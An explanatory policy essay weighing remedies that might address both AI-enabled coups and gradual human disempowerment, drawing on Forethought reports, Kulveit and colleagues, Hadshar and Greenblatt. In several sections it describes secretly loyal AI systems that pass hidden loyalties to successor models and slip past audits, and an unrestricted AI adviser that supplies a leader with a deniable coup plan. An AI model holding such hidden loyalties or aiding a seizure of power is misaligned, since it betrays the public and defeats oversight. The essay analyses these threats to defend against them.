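# Remedies proposed for both AI-enabled power grabs and gradual human disempowerment

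## The two risks, the four remedies and what counts as serving both

AI-enabled power grabs and gradual disempowerment are two ways advanced AI could leave most people with no real say in how their societies run. In an AI-enabled power grab, a person or small group deliberately uses AI to take control of a state or another major institution. When the target is a state, this is also called an AI-enabled coup. Gradual disempowerment is the step-by-step loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces people. It can happen without anyone planning it. Either could end in power concentration, where a few people hold unchecked power over everyone else.

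In early 2025, researchers published long accounts of both AI-enabled power grabs and gradual human disempowerment. Many of the safeguards they and others have proposed address only one of these risks. Four kinds of measure might help with both: transparency about AI capabilities and government use of AI, checks and balances, AI tools for reasoning and coordination, and keeping people at decision points in institutions. Whether they would depends on what the two risks have in common.

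### Seizing power with AI

The fullest account of power grabs is *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought. It is about AI that beats the best human experts at skills such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking, which was well beyond anything that existed when they wrote. They worry most about people who already run a frontier AI project (a developer of the most capable systems of its day), a government or an army.

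On this account, mature democracies rarely see coups because soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same. The plotters can be few. Sixty troops deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, according to Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration*, a 2025 overview for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. But a force that small wins only if everyone else with a gun stands aside. Plotters therefore need a little active help and a great deal of acquiescence, ordinarily from human beings. Forethought names three risk factors that would make plotters less dependent on human cooperation.

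One way AI could enable a power grab is by being openly loyal to an institution's leader. In Forethought's military scenario, officials respond to rising tensions with a rival by buying AI-controlled robots to replace soldiers. The head of state, as commander-in-chief, presses for robots that obey his orders. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state but never settle which takes priority when the two conflict, so the robots will carry out some illegal orders. The scenario doesn't require anyone to be planning a coup when the army buys the robots, which makes it more plausible than one that does.

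A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition, deliberately trained into an AI system, to serve a particular person or group. Suppose the chief executive of an AI company has replaced its engineers with obedient AI and orders that workforce to make the next generation of systems secretly loyal. Each generation passes the loyalty on to the next, and some years later a system that has passed every test is running military hardware. Forethought judged in 2025 that AI deception of this kind was still basic and easy to discover. It is unclear whether that will remain true. Hadshar notes that planting a loyalty might require unusual training data, which an inspector could spot, but that inspectors may not get to see the data or may have only weaker AI to search it with.

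The remaining factor is exclusive access to powerful capabilities. Rising costs or a government merger could reduce the number of frontier projects, and a project whose AI speeds up its own research could pull far ahead of the rest. Access may also narrow within each project, because safety restrictions would bind the staff while their leader demands an exemption, and automation would replace the researchers who now need the best models to do their jobs. Someone with sole access could hack an army's autonomous weapons or secretly build new ones. They could also, without using any robots, run a superhumanly effective political operation that removes legal limits on a president one at a time.

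The factors reinforce one another. An openly obedient AI workforce is ideal for planting secret loyalties, because no human engineers are left to object or alert the press.

### Losing influence without a seizure

In January 2025, Jan Kulveit, Nora Ammann and others set out the idea of gradual disempowerment, which they argued could happen without a sudden jump in what AI can do or a system that visibly turns on its makers. Their argument starts from the observation that large social systems treat people tolerably well partly because they need them. Firms pay wages because they need workers, and they make things people want because those workers are also their customers. States need taxpayers, soldiers and clerks. Culture depends on people to make songs and arguments and decide which to pass on. Votes and laws also matter, but much of the pressure on institutions to treat people well comes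 from this dependence.

AI that can do people's work removes institutions' dependence on them. A company can replace its accounts department with a cheaper system without any sinister intent, and a ministry can do the same to save public money. After enough such decisions, institutions have much less reason to care what people want. Losses in one sphere also spread to others. People who earn nothing pay no income tax, and they have less money to support a newspaper or a political campaign.

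Hadshar argues that even a cynical government has a reason to look after its citizens, because happy, healthy people are more productive, pay more tax and are less likely to rebel. That reason would disappear if AI companies came to supply most of the government's revenue, though elections could continue. In an interview that 80,000 Hours recorded in December 2025, Hadshar imagined a United States in which political parties choose candidates with the help of biased systems run by big technology companies, and jobless voters back whoever offers the most generous handouts. Behind the scenes, a small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment, so the scenario falls somewhere between the two risks, as many plausible futures probably do.

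### What the risks share and where they part

In both risks, institutions stop needing human cooperation. By Hadshar's figures, the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million. Anyone who wants to run a company that size, invade a country or launch a coup needs many people to go along with it, and those people can refuse, quit, strike or leak. A government can lock up a worker, but it cannot transfer the worker's ability to work to somebody more compliant. With capable enough AI, a coup leader could do without soldiers who might disobey, and an ordinary government could ignore a strike.

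A second shared cause is arguably that people lose track of what is going on, which Hadshar calls epistemic interference. Powerful actors may hide what they are doing, AI advisers may favour the companies that built them, and events may move too fast for anyone without the best AI to follow. Hadshar doubts that this alone would produce extreme power concentration, but it would make both risks harder to resist, because people who have not noticed a loss of influence will not organise against it.

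Speed is the obvious difference between the two risks, but it is a less reliable way to tell them apart than it seems, because only some power grabs require a very fast leap in AI capabilities. A company secretly building a robot army would need one, but a head of state could make military AI personally loyal over years, buying from several evenly matched suppliers. An elected leader can also dismantle a constitution slowly and deliberately.

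The two risks also differ in who ends up with power. After a power grab, it is a person or small group, at least at first. Gradual disempowerment could leave a few humans in charge, or it could spread influence across many AI systems that no person controls, so that power shifts without being concentrated. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that she separates the human cases mainly for analytical simplicity and does not think the line between humans and AI systems matters very much.

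Intent matters more for choosing remedies. A power grab has an adversary who will look for the weakest safeguard and exploit it. Guards, audits and criminal penalties are designed for such people. Gradual disempowerment may have no culprit, only thousands of managers and officials making reasonable choices under competitive pressure. In that case, safeguards that work by exposing a plot would not help.

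### The four remedies

Transparency means that people outside an AI company or government agency can find out what its systems can do and how it uses them. For power grabs, this is meant to let rivals, legislators and the public notice a dangerous advantage while they can still act on it. For gradual disempowerment, it would show how far AI has already replaced people, and in which institutions.

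Checks and balances, such as separate branches of government, let independent actors see, delay or block one another's actions. Proposals for AI include giving legislatures and courts access to the best systems, buying military AI from more than one supplier, and training AI to refuse orders that break the law, even from its legitimate operator (law-following AI).

AI reasoning tools help people check facts, forecast, deliberate, negotiate or coordinate. They are meant to help citizens, journalists and judges understand events that have become too fast or complicated to follow unaided. A public that understands its own interests is harder for someone plotting a power grab to fool, and more likely to object when an institution stops serving it.

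A human decision point is a step in an institution's procedure that cannot proceed until a person decides, such as a judge signing a warrant or an officer approving a strike. Of the four remedies, this one acts most directly on the shared cause, because the institution still needs somebody's consent.

### Where the idea of common remedies comes from

When Hadshar released her overview in 2025, she observed that people often work on measures that help with only one of the threats. In her view, that may be fine if the threats are similarly important, but measures that help with all of them look better if one matters far more than the others, or if nobody knows which one does. She suggested transparency about who is using which AI capabilities, and with how much computing power, as a measure that could help with all of them.

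Hadshar gave a longer answer when Zershaaneh Qureshi asked her in the 80,000 Hours interview which measures would serve both risks: better transparency into AI companies, AI tools that help people reason, and better data about what is happening in the world. She also said that strengthening society's checks and balances seemed robust across many of the scenarios. Qureshi wrote in a summary of the interview that the most promising measures strengthen both those checks and people's ability to make sense of events.

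Hadshar's counterexample was the alignment audit, an investigation into whether an AI model has objectives its developer has not disclosed or does not know about. An audit could stop a secretly loyal army from overthrowing a government. It would do very little about gradual disempowerment, where every system may be working as its developer says.

This is the considered opinion of someone who calls the field conceptually confused and her own priorities uncertain. She also told Qureshi that she was less familiar with measures aimed specifically at gradual disempowerment. The list of common remedies therefore comes largely from the power-concentration side, and some of them may fit that side better. Her answer did not include human decision points, so the case for including them rests only on the shared dependence on human cooperation.

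### Four questions for any remedy

The first test of whether a remedy serves both aims is whether it acts on a cause that the two risks share. Alignment audits fail this test, while human decision points pass it easily, at least on paper. Transparency and reasoning tools pass in a different way. They help people see that institutions are ceasing to need them and respond while they still have leverage, but they don't restore that need. If people have already lost their leverage, it is hard to see how they could use the information.

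One test of a remedy is whether it holds when a powerful person tries to remove it. Forethought concedes that a leader on the way to seizing power could remove many safeguards, but gives several reasons for thinking they would help anyway. Some are outside the leader's control, such as a supplier's terms of service, which a government cannot rewrite by itself. Cheap, well-justified safeguards are also awkward to attack in public. Finally, many people who would seize power given an easy opportunity might never look for one, so removing easy opportunities could prevent most attempts. This last argument seems the strongest because it does not require anyone to defeat a determined president. The others depend on suppliers, courts or rival officials still having enough power of their own to resist.

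Even if nobody attacks a remedy, people may find it burdensome and stop using it. This is the main danger for remedies to gradual disempowerment. A firm that keeps a person involved in every decision will be slower than a competitor that does not, so the practice could die out without anyone intending harm. The same problem matters for power grabs. In another of Forethought's scenarios, engineers at an AI company ask for ethical limits on a new system long before anyone tries to seize power, but management persuades everyone that the limits would hurt productivity. The system later helps to plant secret loyalties, because doing so is unethical but not illegal.

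The last question is whether the remedy reduces the danger or only moves power to another actor. Government oversight of AI companies makes a coup by a company less likely but may make one by officials easier. Hadshar sees the same problem with her own example, the alignment audit. A well-meaning company might have planted a secret loyalty so that it could switch its systems off if a government abused them, and a thorough audit would remove that option. A tool that helps citizens coordinate can also help conspirators. She compares the problem to framing the US Constitution, where each new check needs its own check, until at some point the drafters stop and call the system balanced.

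The same question applies when nobody is trying to seize power. If millions of people come to rely on one company's AI to find out what is true, they may be better informed, but the company will also gain influence over them that no one voted to give it.

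## Arguments for transparency and for checks and balances

People who fear an AI-enabled power grab and people who fear gradual disempowerment both ask for more transparency. The first group wants to expose plans that a few people are hiding. The second wants to know how far AI has replaced people overall, which nobody is measuring even though the replacement happens mostly in the open.

### What people would need to know

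The facts useful for preventing power grabs concern a handful of organisations. Forethought's coups report recommends that AI developers disclose what their systems can do, including unreleased models used internally. Secret loyalties and runaway leads would most likely start with an unreleased model that does the company's AI research. Forethought recommends that outside evaluators test such a model before the company's staff start using it.

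Developers would also disclose who is using their AI, for what purpose and with how much computing power. Computing power is worth tracking because the largest jobs are the most likely to produce a secretly loyal model that others cannot detect. Users should always be able to read the model spec, which states how an AI model should behave and which developers train the model to follow. They could then check that nobody has designed the system to work against them. Forethought also wants developers to publish how well their models follow the spec, what safeguards they have against coups, and their own assessment of the risk.

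Publishing all of this information would be the best policy if coups were the only danger, but some of it could help a foreign adversary, enable misuse or reveal trade secrets. Forethought therefore proposes sharing the sensitive parts with several groups: a substantial number of the developer's employees, executive branch officials, legislators from every major party, and expert bodies such as government AI safety institutes and independent auditors. The auditors would need deep access because most politicians cannot tell whether a technical disclosure is accurate or a redaction is justified. Whistleblower protections would serve as a backup if these measures failed. Sharing with all these groups makes sense because a plotter would have to deceive or recruit people who stand to gain from exposing the plot, especially opposition legislators.

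Tracking gradual disempowerment calls for something closer to national statistics. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, point out that labour's share of American GDP has stayed at around 60% for over a century. They would measure AI's share separately from those of labour and capital. They would also track the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, and how much money those systems spend without supervision. Their political measures include AI's role in courts, policymaking and the security forces, and the complexity of legislation, as a rough sign of whether people can still understand the law. For culture, they suggest measuring how much widely consumed content people still create.

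Detecting a power grab and tracking gradual disempowerment mostly require different facts. A developer could disclose everything on Forethought's list without telling the public whether people matter less than they used to in banking or tax policy, which the developer doesn't know either. Knowing that AI's share of GDP had risen wouldn't help anyone find a conspirator. The two sets of facts overlap mainly in government. The extent to which AI has replaced soldiers, police officers and civil servants shows both how few people a plotter would need and how much the state still depends on its citizens, so it is probably the disclosure most worth fighting for on both grounds.

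Disempowerment is also hard to measure. Kulveit and colleagues concede that there is often no outside reference point, and they list as an open question how to tell AI that helps people from AI that displaces them. If a company's board approves whatever its AI system recommends, it is not obvious who made the decision. The complexity of legislation is a weak indicator by itself, because lawyers can write impenetrable statutes without AI. AI's share of GDP looks more promising. In one of the paper's scenarios, the economy grows quickly and people may even live better while they steadily lose their say over what it produces. The usual indicators would show only the improvements, and AI's share of GDP would help correct that impression.

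### Why knowing may change little

Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, a 2026 list of proposals, argues that takeovers usually need secrecy because too many people would oppose them. Exposing a plot therefore makes it more likely to fail, at least while other people can still stop it.

A firm that replaces its staff with AI has no such secret to protect, and a new national statistic would not ease the competitive pressure to do so. Kulveit and colleagues therefore propose rules as well as measurement. Governments could require human oversight of critical decisions, restrict the assets that AI systems may own, or tax AI revenue and use the money to subsidise human participation in important sectors. But these rules often sacrifice some of the value that AI could produce, and the more they sacrifice, the more a firm gains by evading them. Countries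 face the same temptation. If only some of them limit AI, the strongest economies could be those where people have the least influence. For these reasons, Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps.

The statistics would still be useful, because only a rule that binds competitors together would change the incentive to delegate, and such a rule requires measurement. A government cannot tax AI revenue that it has not defined, and two countries cannot hold each other to a limit on delegation that neither can measure. Transparency can therefore hinder a power grab almost directly, but against gradual disempowerment it only prepares for the much harder step of adopting a binding rule.

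### Dividing control of government AI

Checks and balances are meant to ensure that someone can act on what transparency reveals. For the military, Forethought's coups report starts from the rule that no one person should control enough autonomous weapons to stage a coup. An army could keep its existing chain of command and put lower-level officers in charge of small groups of machines, so that a general could move a large force only through human subordinates. Alternatively, the machines could form one large force that follows orders only after several people approve them, perhaps with a court able to veto unlawful orders.

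Forethought presents these designs as two ways to achieve the same goal, which may be true for preventing coups. The difference matters for gradual disempowerment, because the first design keeps many officers in posts that the army cannot do without, while the second might need only a dozen people's signatures.

Buying from several suppliers also guards against secret loyalties in the weapons themselves. If one supplier has subverted its weapons, the others' weapons can still resist. But if every supplier uses the same developer's AI to design and pilot its weapons, they could all share any loyalty hidden in that AI. Forethought would therefore require AI from different developers as well as hardware from different factories. It also suggests a remote off-switch that people control, hard-coded so that it would work even if the neural network running the weapon did not behave as intended.

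Legislatures and courts could not check the executive well if it alone had the best AI. In the United States, according to Forethought's 2026 proposals, a recent executive order already gives parts of the government up to 30 days with frontier models before other trusted partners receive them. The suggested remedies are training for lawmakers and judges, custom-built tools, fellowships that bring technical experts into Congress, and a revived Office of Technology Assessment, which used to advise Congress on such questions. The coups report goes further, recommending that legislators from several parties get the same access as the head of state to any AI system that is too dangerous to release but could give superhuman political or strategic advice.

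Overseers also need records to inspect, which AI companies often cannot provide because their government contracts forbid them to retain any data. Forethought's 2026 proposals would have agencies keep comprehensive logs of their AI use and would make those logs federal records. Software would search for suspicious behaviour by AI systems and automatically alert an oversight body, ideally a congressional committee or something like the special court that reviews intelligence surveillance. The proposals would also give the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive for Congress, more capacity to examine AI in national security, and would make it easier for whistleblowers in that field to talk to Congress.

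One argument for transparency is that an AI workforce might be easier to audit than a human one, since it automatically leaves records and often writes out its reasoning. The written reasoning helps only if it is complete and honest, but a log of actions would be valuable even without it. Who receives the alerts seems more important. A warning about the president is of little use if it goes to the president's own appointee. A bipartisan committee is a better recipient, provided it can respond before the operation is over.

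The same logs could help with gradual disempowerment by showing which public decisions officials have handed to AI. They would also create a reason to hand over more, because no human staff could read the records of a largely automated agency, and Congress would need AI to monitor the executive's AI. Kulveit and colleagues foresee oversight boards that still formally exist but depend on more AI for their reviews. Using AI to monitor AI might work well against a coup if the two branches used systems from different developers, but it would do little to keep people involved.

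One proposal in the coups report serves both aims. Forethought wants employees of AI companies to keep their influence over development even after AI could replace them. Plotters would then have to get past those employees, and the company would still depend on human consent. But the company would also bear a cost that its competitors might avoid, which raises the problem of incentives again.

### Checks that strengthen somebody else

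Every check gives power to whoever operates it, which is a problem in both of Hadshar's examples. An alignment audit may deprive a well-meaning company of its hidden switch against an abusive government, and government oversight of companies may strengthen officials. Whether to accept either trade-off depends on whom one fears more. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Qureshi asked Hadshar whether companies or governments deserve more trust, and she replied that there is no robust answer. She said that if people had to choose Google or the US government as dictator of the world, some would definitely choose Google because they think governments are inefficient and have bad incentives, while others would choose the government because it is more representative and faces stronger checks.

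She avoids making the choice by adding counterweights, as constitutions do. With audits, for example, outside auditors might search a company's models for secret loyalties, which would protect the state from the company. The auditors would also report to legislators from every party, to stop officials from using the results for themselves. Because the company could no longer control its models secretly, its contract would give it an open right to veto dangerous uses of its systems. That veto could make national defence depend on one chief executive, so the government would buy from several companies.

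The open veto is the most interesting step because it would offer some of the same protection as a benevolent secret loyalty without requiring anyone to trust a hidden mechanism. The coups report supports contracts that give both companies and governments this kind of bargaining power, and describes them as one of the more practical ways to divide authority. But officials who can read the veto can also plan around it, and a determined government might find a more accommodating supplier. Adding counterweights probably reduces the danger overall without removing the underlying trade-off.

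The chain of checks also has to end somewhere, and the coups report illustrates why that is difficult. Suppose military AI must obey the law, and a committee interprets the law where it is ambiguous. If developers train every system to defer completely to the committee, its members can stage a coup. Courts don't have that power today because people would stop deferring to them if their rulings became sufficiently unreasonable. For example, the army would be unlikely to support a supreme court that baselessly awarded itself the powers of the other branches. Forethought suggests training AI to predict what the committee would say if its members were in their right minds and acting in good faith, but admits that this is less well defined.

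In existing constitutions, checks ultimately depend on many people being able to refuse to go along. Hadshar relies on such people too. She takes some hope from the fact that many people now hold a little power each, and thinks AI tools might help them use it together. Yet the spread of AI could take that power away. In a remark Qureshi quotes in her summary, Hadshar doubts that checks which evolved over centuries for human speeds will simply carry over to AI. The comparison with the Constitution is less reassuring than it sounds, because its framers never had to design for soldiers and clerks who could not refuse.

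### Why institutions may not correct one another

Kulveit and colleagues have a deeper objection to relying on checks and balances, which is that the influence of one social system on another has no built-in tendency to favour people. The state can regulate the economy and culture can restrain the state, as people naturally expect, but the same influence can spread a failure as easily as correct it. The tobacco industry spent decades using its money to influence both government policy and public attitudes, and states have used their control over information to make the seizure of property look legitimate.

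Even a sincere correction can make things worse. Suppose AI takes most people's jobs, and the state responds by taxing AI companies and giving the money to citizens. The payments would keep people fed and appear to solve the economic problem, but citizens would then depend on a government that relies much less on their work and taxes. That reliance gave the government a reason to listen to them. Economic influence would shift from citizens to the state. Kulveit and colleagues call this a shifted burden, because everything would then depend on the state staying responsive while its reasons to do so weaken.

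They find the same pattern between the state and culture. A state that protects people from harmful AI-driven culture gains more control over what they can say and think. Giving individuals more power over the state, for example through more direct democracy, leaves the state more exposed to changes in the culture.

This suggests that the form of redistribution matters, not that redistribution is a mistake. People without wages need an income, and refusing them one would hardly preserve their political influence. Citizens who own shares in AI companies might be harder to ignore than citizens who receive a monthly payment at the government's discretion. But even ownership may not be enough. Kulveit and colleagues relay a comparison with the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. The best historical test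 of the general argument is probably the record of states funded by oil revenue rather than taxes.

The objection applies much less to power grabs, because checks and balances work by setting one person's interests against another's. If a president tries to seize power, legislators, judges and company executives all stand to lose, which gives them a reason to resist. In gradual disempowerment, institutions remain formally independent, but their interests may align, leaving them nothing to disagree about. The legislature could block the automation of the civil service, but it is probably automating its own drafting for the same reasons. Courts under pressure to clear a backlog also have little reason to object.

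*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes a different set of balances. It would treat some advanced AI systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises, and trace how economic, epistemic, narrative, authoritative and physical power moves among the four. This classification is based on what the systems do and does not imply that they are conscious or deserve rights. The approach can reveal shifts in power that nobody planned, which existing laws on products and platforms tend to miss. It would be a risky way to think about power grabs, however, because a secretly loyal system is its owner's instrument, and the owner would benefit if others treated it as an independent actor.

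### Whether the safeguards would last

Forethought argues that safeguards can survive an ambitious leader, partly because of the limits built into suppliers' terms and partly because removing transparency or shared authority would hurt other powerful people, who could fight the change. A coalition may be strong enough to preserve a safeguard even where the leader has the formal right to remove it.

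Forethought imagines an opportunistic leader who has never considered a coup until a superintelligent adviser with no restrictions points out that seizing power is the best way to achieve the leader's goals and supplies a deniable plan. If the leader could consult only systems that refuse such requests, the idea might never come up. This is a reason to limit access to unrestricted models, even if a sufficiently determined person could get around the limits.

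Forethought's broadest reason for hope is that nobody yet knows who will be in a position to seize power. Even powerful leaders should therefore want strong protections, because the eventual dictator will probably be somebody else. The argument seems right, but it loses its force for anyone who learns that they are comfortably ahead, and that person's agreement matters most. So the protections need to be in place before anyone has such a lead.

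How durable these safeguards are depends partly on their legal form. A company can adopt or drop an internal policy quickly, whereas a law is hard to pass or repeal. American rules on autonomous weapons are currently in a Defense Department directive, which the government could rescind at any time, as Forethought noted in its 2026 proposals. Forethought instead suggests using the defence and intelligence bills that Congress has to pass every year, where the bar for adding a provision is lower. It also notes that Congress has more incentive to oversee a president from the other party. Democrats won both houses in November 2026, so that incentive will exist from January.

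Little of this applies to gradual disempowerment. When a ministry drops a slow human review, no powerful person loses enough to build a coalition against it, and the veil of ignorance does not help because each institution already knows that dropping the review would save it money. Forethought's advice to keep the burden of safeguards low does apply. Engineers who find a way to preserve human control with little loss of productivity help with both risks, and may achieve more than a stricter rule that everyone wants to escape.

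### One AI project or several

Decisions about who develops frontier AI could matter more than any safeguard added later. In June 2026, Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* that President Donald Trump had said the US government might take equity stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Three days later, the R Street Institute published *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in which Adam Thierer argues that every communications revolution produces calls for central control. By contrast, Ackerman (2026) argues in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* that oligarchs cannot be left in charge of such a dangerous technology. An equity stake is much less than a single state project, but the dispute is again about whether companies or officials are the greater danger.

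The most careful comparison is Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Davidson and Hadshar. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do essentially all the work people can. Merging the Western projects would reduce the race between them, which could leave more time for safety. It would also leave fewer security systems to defend and more money for defending them. But China might respond by speeding up its own programme and trying harder to steal the results. Competitors also sometimes push one another towards safety, because they scrutinise each other's systems and want to look responsible. Davidson and Hadshar find the overall effect on security and on the race with China unclear.

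They are more confident that a merger would concentrate power. There would be no Western rival with the expertise and motive to expose wrongdoing. The merged project would have less reason to sell its best systems, so everyone else would have weaker AI. It would also be closer to the government, because a president has limited attention and could give more of it to one project than to each of five. The coups report adds that only the project itself would know enough to audit its models for secret loyalties, and the AI systems it used for the audit might have secret loyalties too.

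A government could build checks into such a project by letting many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell them, or by forbidding the project to lobby politicians or invest in the media. Davidson and Hadshar answer that these checks would be easier to reverse than competition between rival companies, because the checks would be matters of policy, while rival companies have to compete to survive. They had seen no plan that came close to being robust enough. Their best guess, which they call very uncertain, is that centralisation would do more harm than good. *AI centralization and the one ring*, a deliberately one-sided case against a single leading project, concedes that separate developers may find it harder to coordinate on high safety standards.

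An international body could avoid some of these dangers. People often model a big AI effort on the Manhattan Project, but *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (William MacAskill and Hadshar, Forethought, 2025) instead suggests Intelsat, which built the first global communications satellite network. The United States held 60.1% of the votes when Intelsat began in 1964, and the rules kept its share from falling below 50.5%. Important decisions also needed 12.5% from other members, so the United States could block any decision but could not make the most important ones alone. Private companies competed for contracts to develop the technology, and the network covered every continent within five years.

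The United States later accepted a smaller role. It had promised to renegotiate, and the permanent agreements that took effect in 1973 capped its vote at 40%. This is encouraging, but the analogy looks weakest here. A country that controlled superhuman AI at the end of the interim period would have far more to give up than a country with a lead in satellites, and its partners would be far less able to insist that it give up power.

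MacAskill turned the model into a concrete plan in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). The United States would have 52% of the votes and could decide most questions alone. Major decisions, such as what values to train into the AI and when to deploy it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members. With the nine founders he suggests, any four could block a major decision. Leaders of all nine could switch off the data centres, half of which would be in the United States. Each founder would also hold part of the encrypted AI model, so that nobody could take all of it.

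Compared with a national project, this gives real power to people whom no single president can dismiss. It is less clear that it preserves competition. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Hadshar said that an Intelsat-style body could limit much of the risk by contracting with several similarly capable companies, unless a very rapid leap in AI put one of them far ahead. She was wary of international projects in general, because they require designing from scratch an institution on which everything then depends. MacAskill's plan would contract with "a company or companies", and its members would ban frontier training outside the project. If there were only one contractor, many governments would be watching a single developer, and most of the problems with secret loyalties would return. The plan should therefore require several contractors.

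Competition between developers is a valuable check on anyone trying to seize power, but it worsens gradual disempowerment by driving firms and countries to replace people before they have worked out how to keep any influence. MacAskill wants a temporary monopoly so that developers can slow down, and Kulveit and colleagues think limits on AI will fail without international coordination. A body with several contractors might provide some coordination and some checks, with governments agreeing on the pace while companies check one another's systems. But countries outside the project would give up their own frontier training in return for cheap access to its AI and a share of its equity. They would then depend on the project much as citizens without jobs would depend on the state.

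## Arguments for AI reasoning tools and for keeping people in decisions

Disclosure and divided authority only work if somebody understands what is happening and can still object. AI reasoning tools could improve people's understanding, and keeping people in decisions could preserve their power to object. The two remedies are in tension because the first gives AI a larger role in how people think, while the second limits its role in what institutions do.

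### The case for reasoning tools

In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar said that if she had to pick one area to work on, it would be the tools and data that help people make sense of events, because these could be useful however power becomes concentrated. A good forecasting or fact-checking system could help a legislator see through a president's pretext for emergency powers, or help a ministry notice that it can no longer run without its AI supplier.

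Hadshar (2026) gives the argument in more detail in *Epistemic interventions are a promising way to reduce power concentration*. She wrote the note in half an hour and made it deliberately one-sided, expecting others to supply the case against. She starts from history, noting that leaders who dismantle democracies usually try to control information and that one theory treats coups as coordination games, in which each officer backs the side the others seem likely to back.

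Hadshar then imagines a country where everyone correctly understands their own interests. An aspiring autocrat would struggle to win a referendum or a legislative majority for removing limits on their power, unless removing them would benefit most people. Courts and legislatures respond to public opinion, so they would find it easier to resist such a person. Voters might even see that a better-funded Congress was good for them.

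She admits that a president could still be so strong that public opposition no longer matters, or could collude with powerful private actors. She answers the first problem by arguing that people who understood their interests should have seen the danger coming and organised earlier. That is fair when a president gathers power openly, but the public couldn't see a secret loyalty. Collusion looks like the worse gap, because the AI companies whose models power the tools are among the private actors who might collude.

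The tools can be useful even if not everyone uses them. Tracing where a claim or image came from is most useful when a whole society trusts the method, but journalists could expose a great deal with automated searches of public sources that nobody else had. A handful of leaders might avoid disastrous choices if an AI adviser prompted them to reconsider. The proposal is much more practical if it doesn't depend on wide adoption, but it is also less of a remedy for gradual disempowerment, since tools that only influential people use would help ordinary citizens indirectly at best.

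Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), by Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt, adds tools that help people reach agreements and keep them. Negotiations often fail because there are too many parties, too little time, or secrets that each side is afraid to reveal. An AI system could take in both sides' confidential information, search for a deal that suits them both, and disclose only the deal. An AI arms inspector could examine a site and report only whether its owner was complying with a treaty.

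The inspector may be the most useful idea here for gradual disempowerment. Two countries might both prefer to keep people in charge of their economies but still automate as fast as they can, because neither trusts the other to hold back. An inspector that leaked no secrets would let each country check on the other, but both would have to trust it, which would be difficult if one of them had built it.

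Companies will presumably build many of these tools anyway once the technology allows, but Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt argue that having them a few months sooner could matter. When AI is improving quickly, a small speed-up could change which capability arrives first. Reliable fact-checking, for example, would be more useful if it came before cheap mass persuasion than after. People who want to speed up a tool can assemble training data, write tests that measure its quality, or make it easier to use, and they rarely need anyone's permission, whereas delaying a dangerous capability usually requires wide agreement.

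Hadshar likes AI reasoning tools because they don't rely on good government or company policy and could survive if both went wrong. But they are only partly independent, because a tool that runs on a company's model stops working if the company withdraws access.

### An AI representative for every person

In *The best approaches for mitigating "the intelligence curse" (or gradual disempowerment)*, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) proposes that every person have an AI representative aligned to them personally. "The intelligence curse" is another name for the worry that people will lose power once their labour has no value. The AI representative would advise people on how to advance their interests and, at their direction, pursue those interests itself.

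Such a representative could invest someone's savings as skilfully as a large fund invests its own money. It could warn shareholders that they were losing control of a company, or voters that elections would soon stop controlling the government. It would point out when its client was making a mistake by the client's own standards. The proposal assumes that ordinary people still have a lot of power through their votes, savings and legal rights, and that with good enough help they could use that power to avoid losing it. Greenblatt, who spent about an hour and a half on the proposal, thinks it would mostly solve the problem if it were adopted early enough. He doubts that gradual disempowerment would reach all of humanity, but finds it quite plausible that power would become concentrated in a smaller group.

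An AI company has an obvious incentive to sell a representative that serves the company a little as well as the customer. Greenblatt proposes mandatory interoperability, a law or norm requiring developers to let other firms fine-tune their models, which means training them further to change their behavior. Fine-tuning can change a model much more deeply than written instructions can. Inspectors could check that the developer was providing proper access. More robustly, the developer could give its models to secure third parties that would run the fine-tuning service themselves. Many firms could then compete to offer the version most faithful to its user.

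Greenblatt compares this to rules that separate telephone networks from the companies selling services over them. Developers would still earn money from the underlying model. A common safeguard would block help with biological weapons, but developers could not use their terms of service to control what else customers do. He would also press developers to release new models more often, so that people's representatives are not far behind the systems companies use internally.

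Unlike publishing powerful models for anyone to download, this scheme would spread control without also spreading the means to make a bioweapon. However, it is vulnerable to power grabs, which Greenblatt set aside. If a developer had planted a secret loyalty in the original model, fine-tuning might not remove it, and millions of people would be taking advice from a model that serves someone else. The scheme would therefore need alignment audits.

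One reader of Greenblatt's post objected that AI companies gain power from their profits and from having better models than the public, and that fine-tuning access changes neither. Another replied that competition between fine-tuning firms could push prices down. Both points seem right. More frequent releases would narrow the gap between public and private models, so that part of the plan probably deserves more attention than Greenblatt gives it.

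### Stronger opponents and unwelcome advice

Kulveit, the lead author of the original paper on gradual disempowerment, responded in June 2025 with *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerment*. He argues that companies and governments will presumably get AI representatives too, and that they will be able to pay for better ones. Hadshar likewise expects rich people to have much better access to AI than everyone else.

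Kulveit thinks that even if citizens had personal AI representatives, AI would widen the advantage a large company already has over a citizen who sues it. Today both sides rely on human thinking, and a clever person can sometimes outwit the company's cleverest employee. The company also loses time and information whenever its staff pass work to one another. With AI, it could buy a stronger model and let it reason for longer, and thousands of copies could share everything they learn. Personal representatives would find it harder to work together because their clients want different things. Even if a law limited everyone to the same model, the company could run more copies.

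A comment under Greenblatt's post raises a problem of timing. While AI is only moderately capable, results still depend on the user's skill, so a worker with an AI adviser would face full-time corporate lawyers with AI advisers of their own. By the time AI is good enough that the user's skill doesn't matter, it will probably have taken the worker's job and the leverage that came with it. The commenter asks what the representative of someone with no job and few resources could bargain with.

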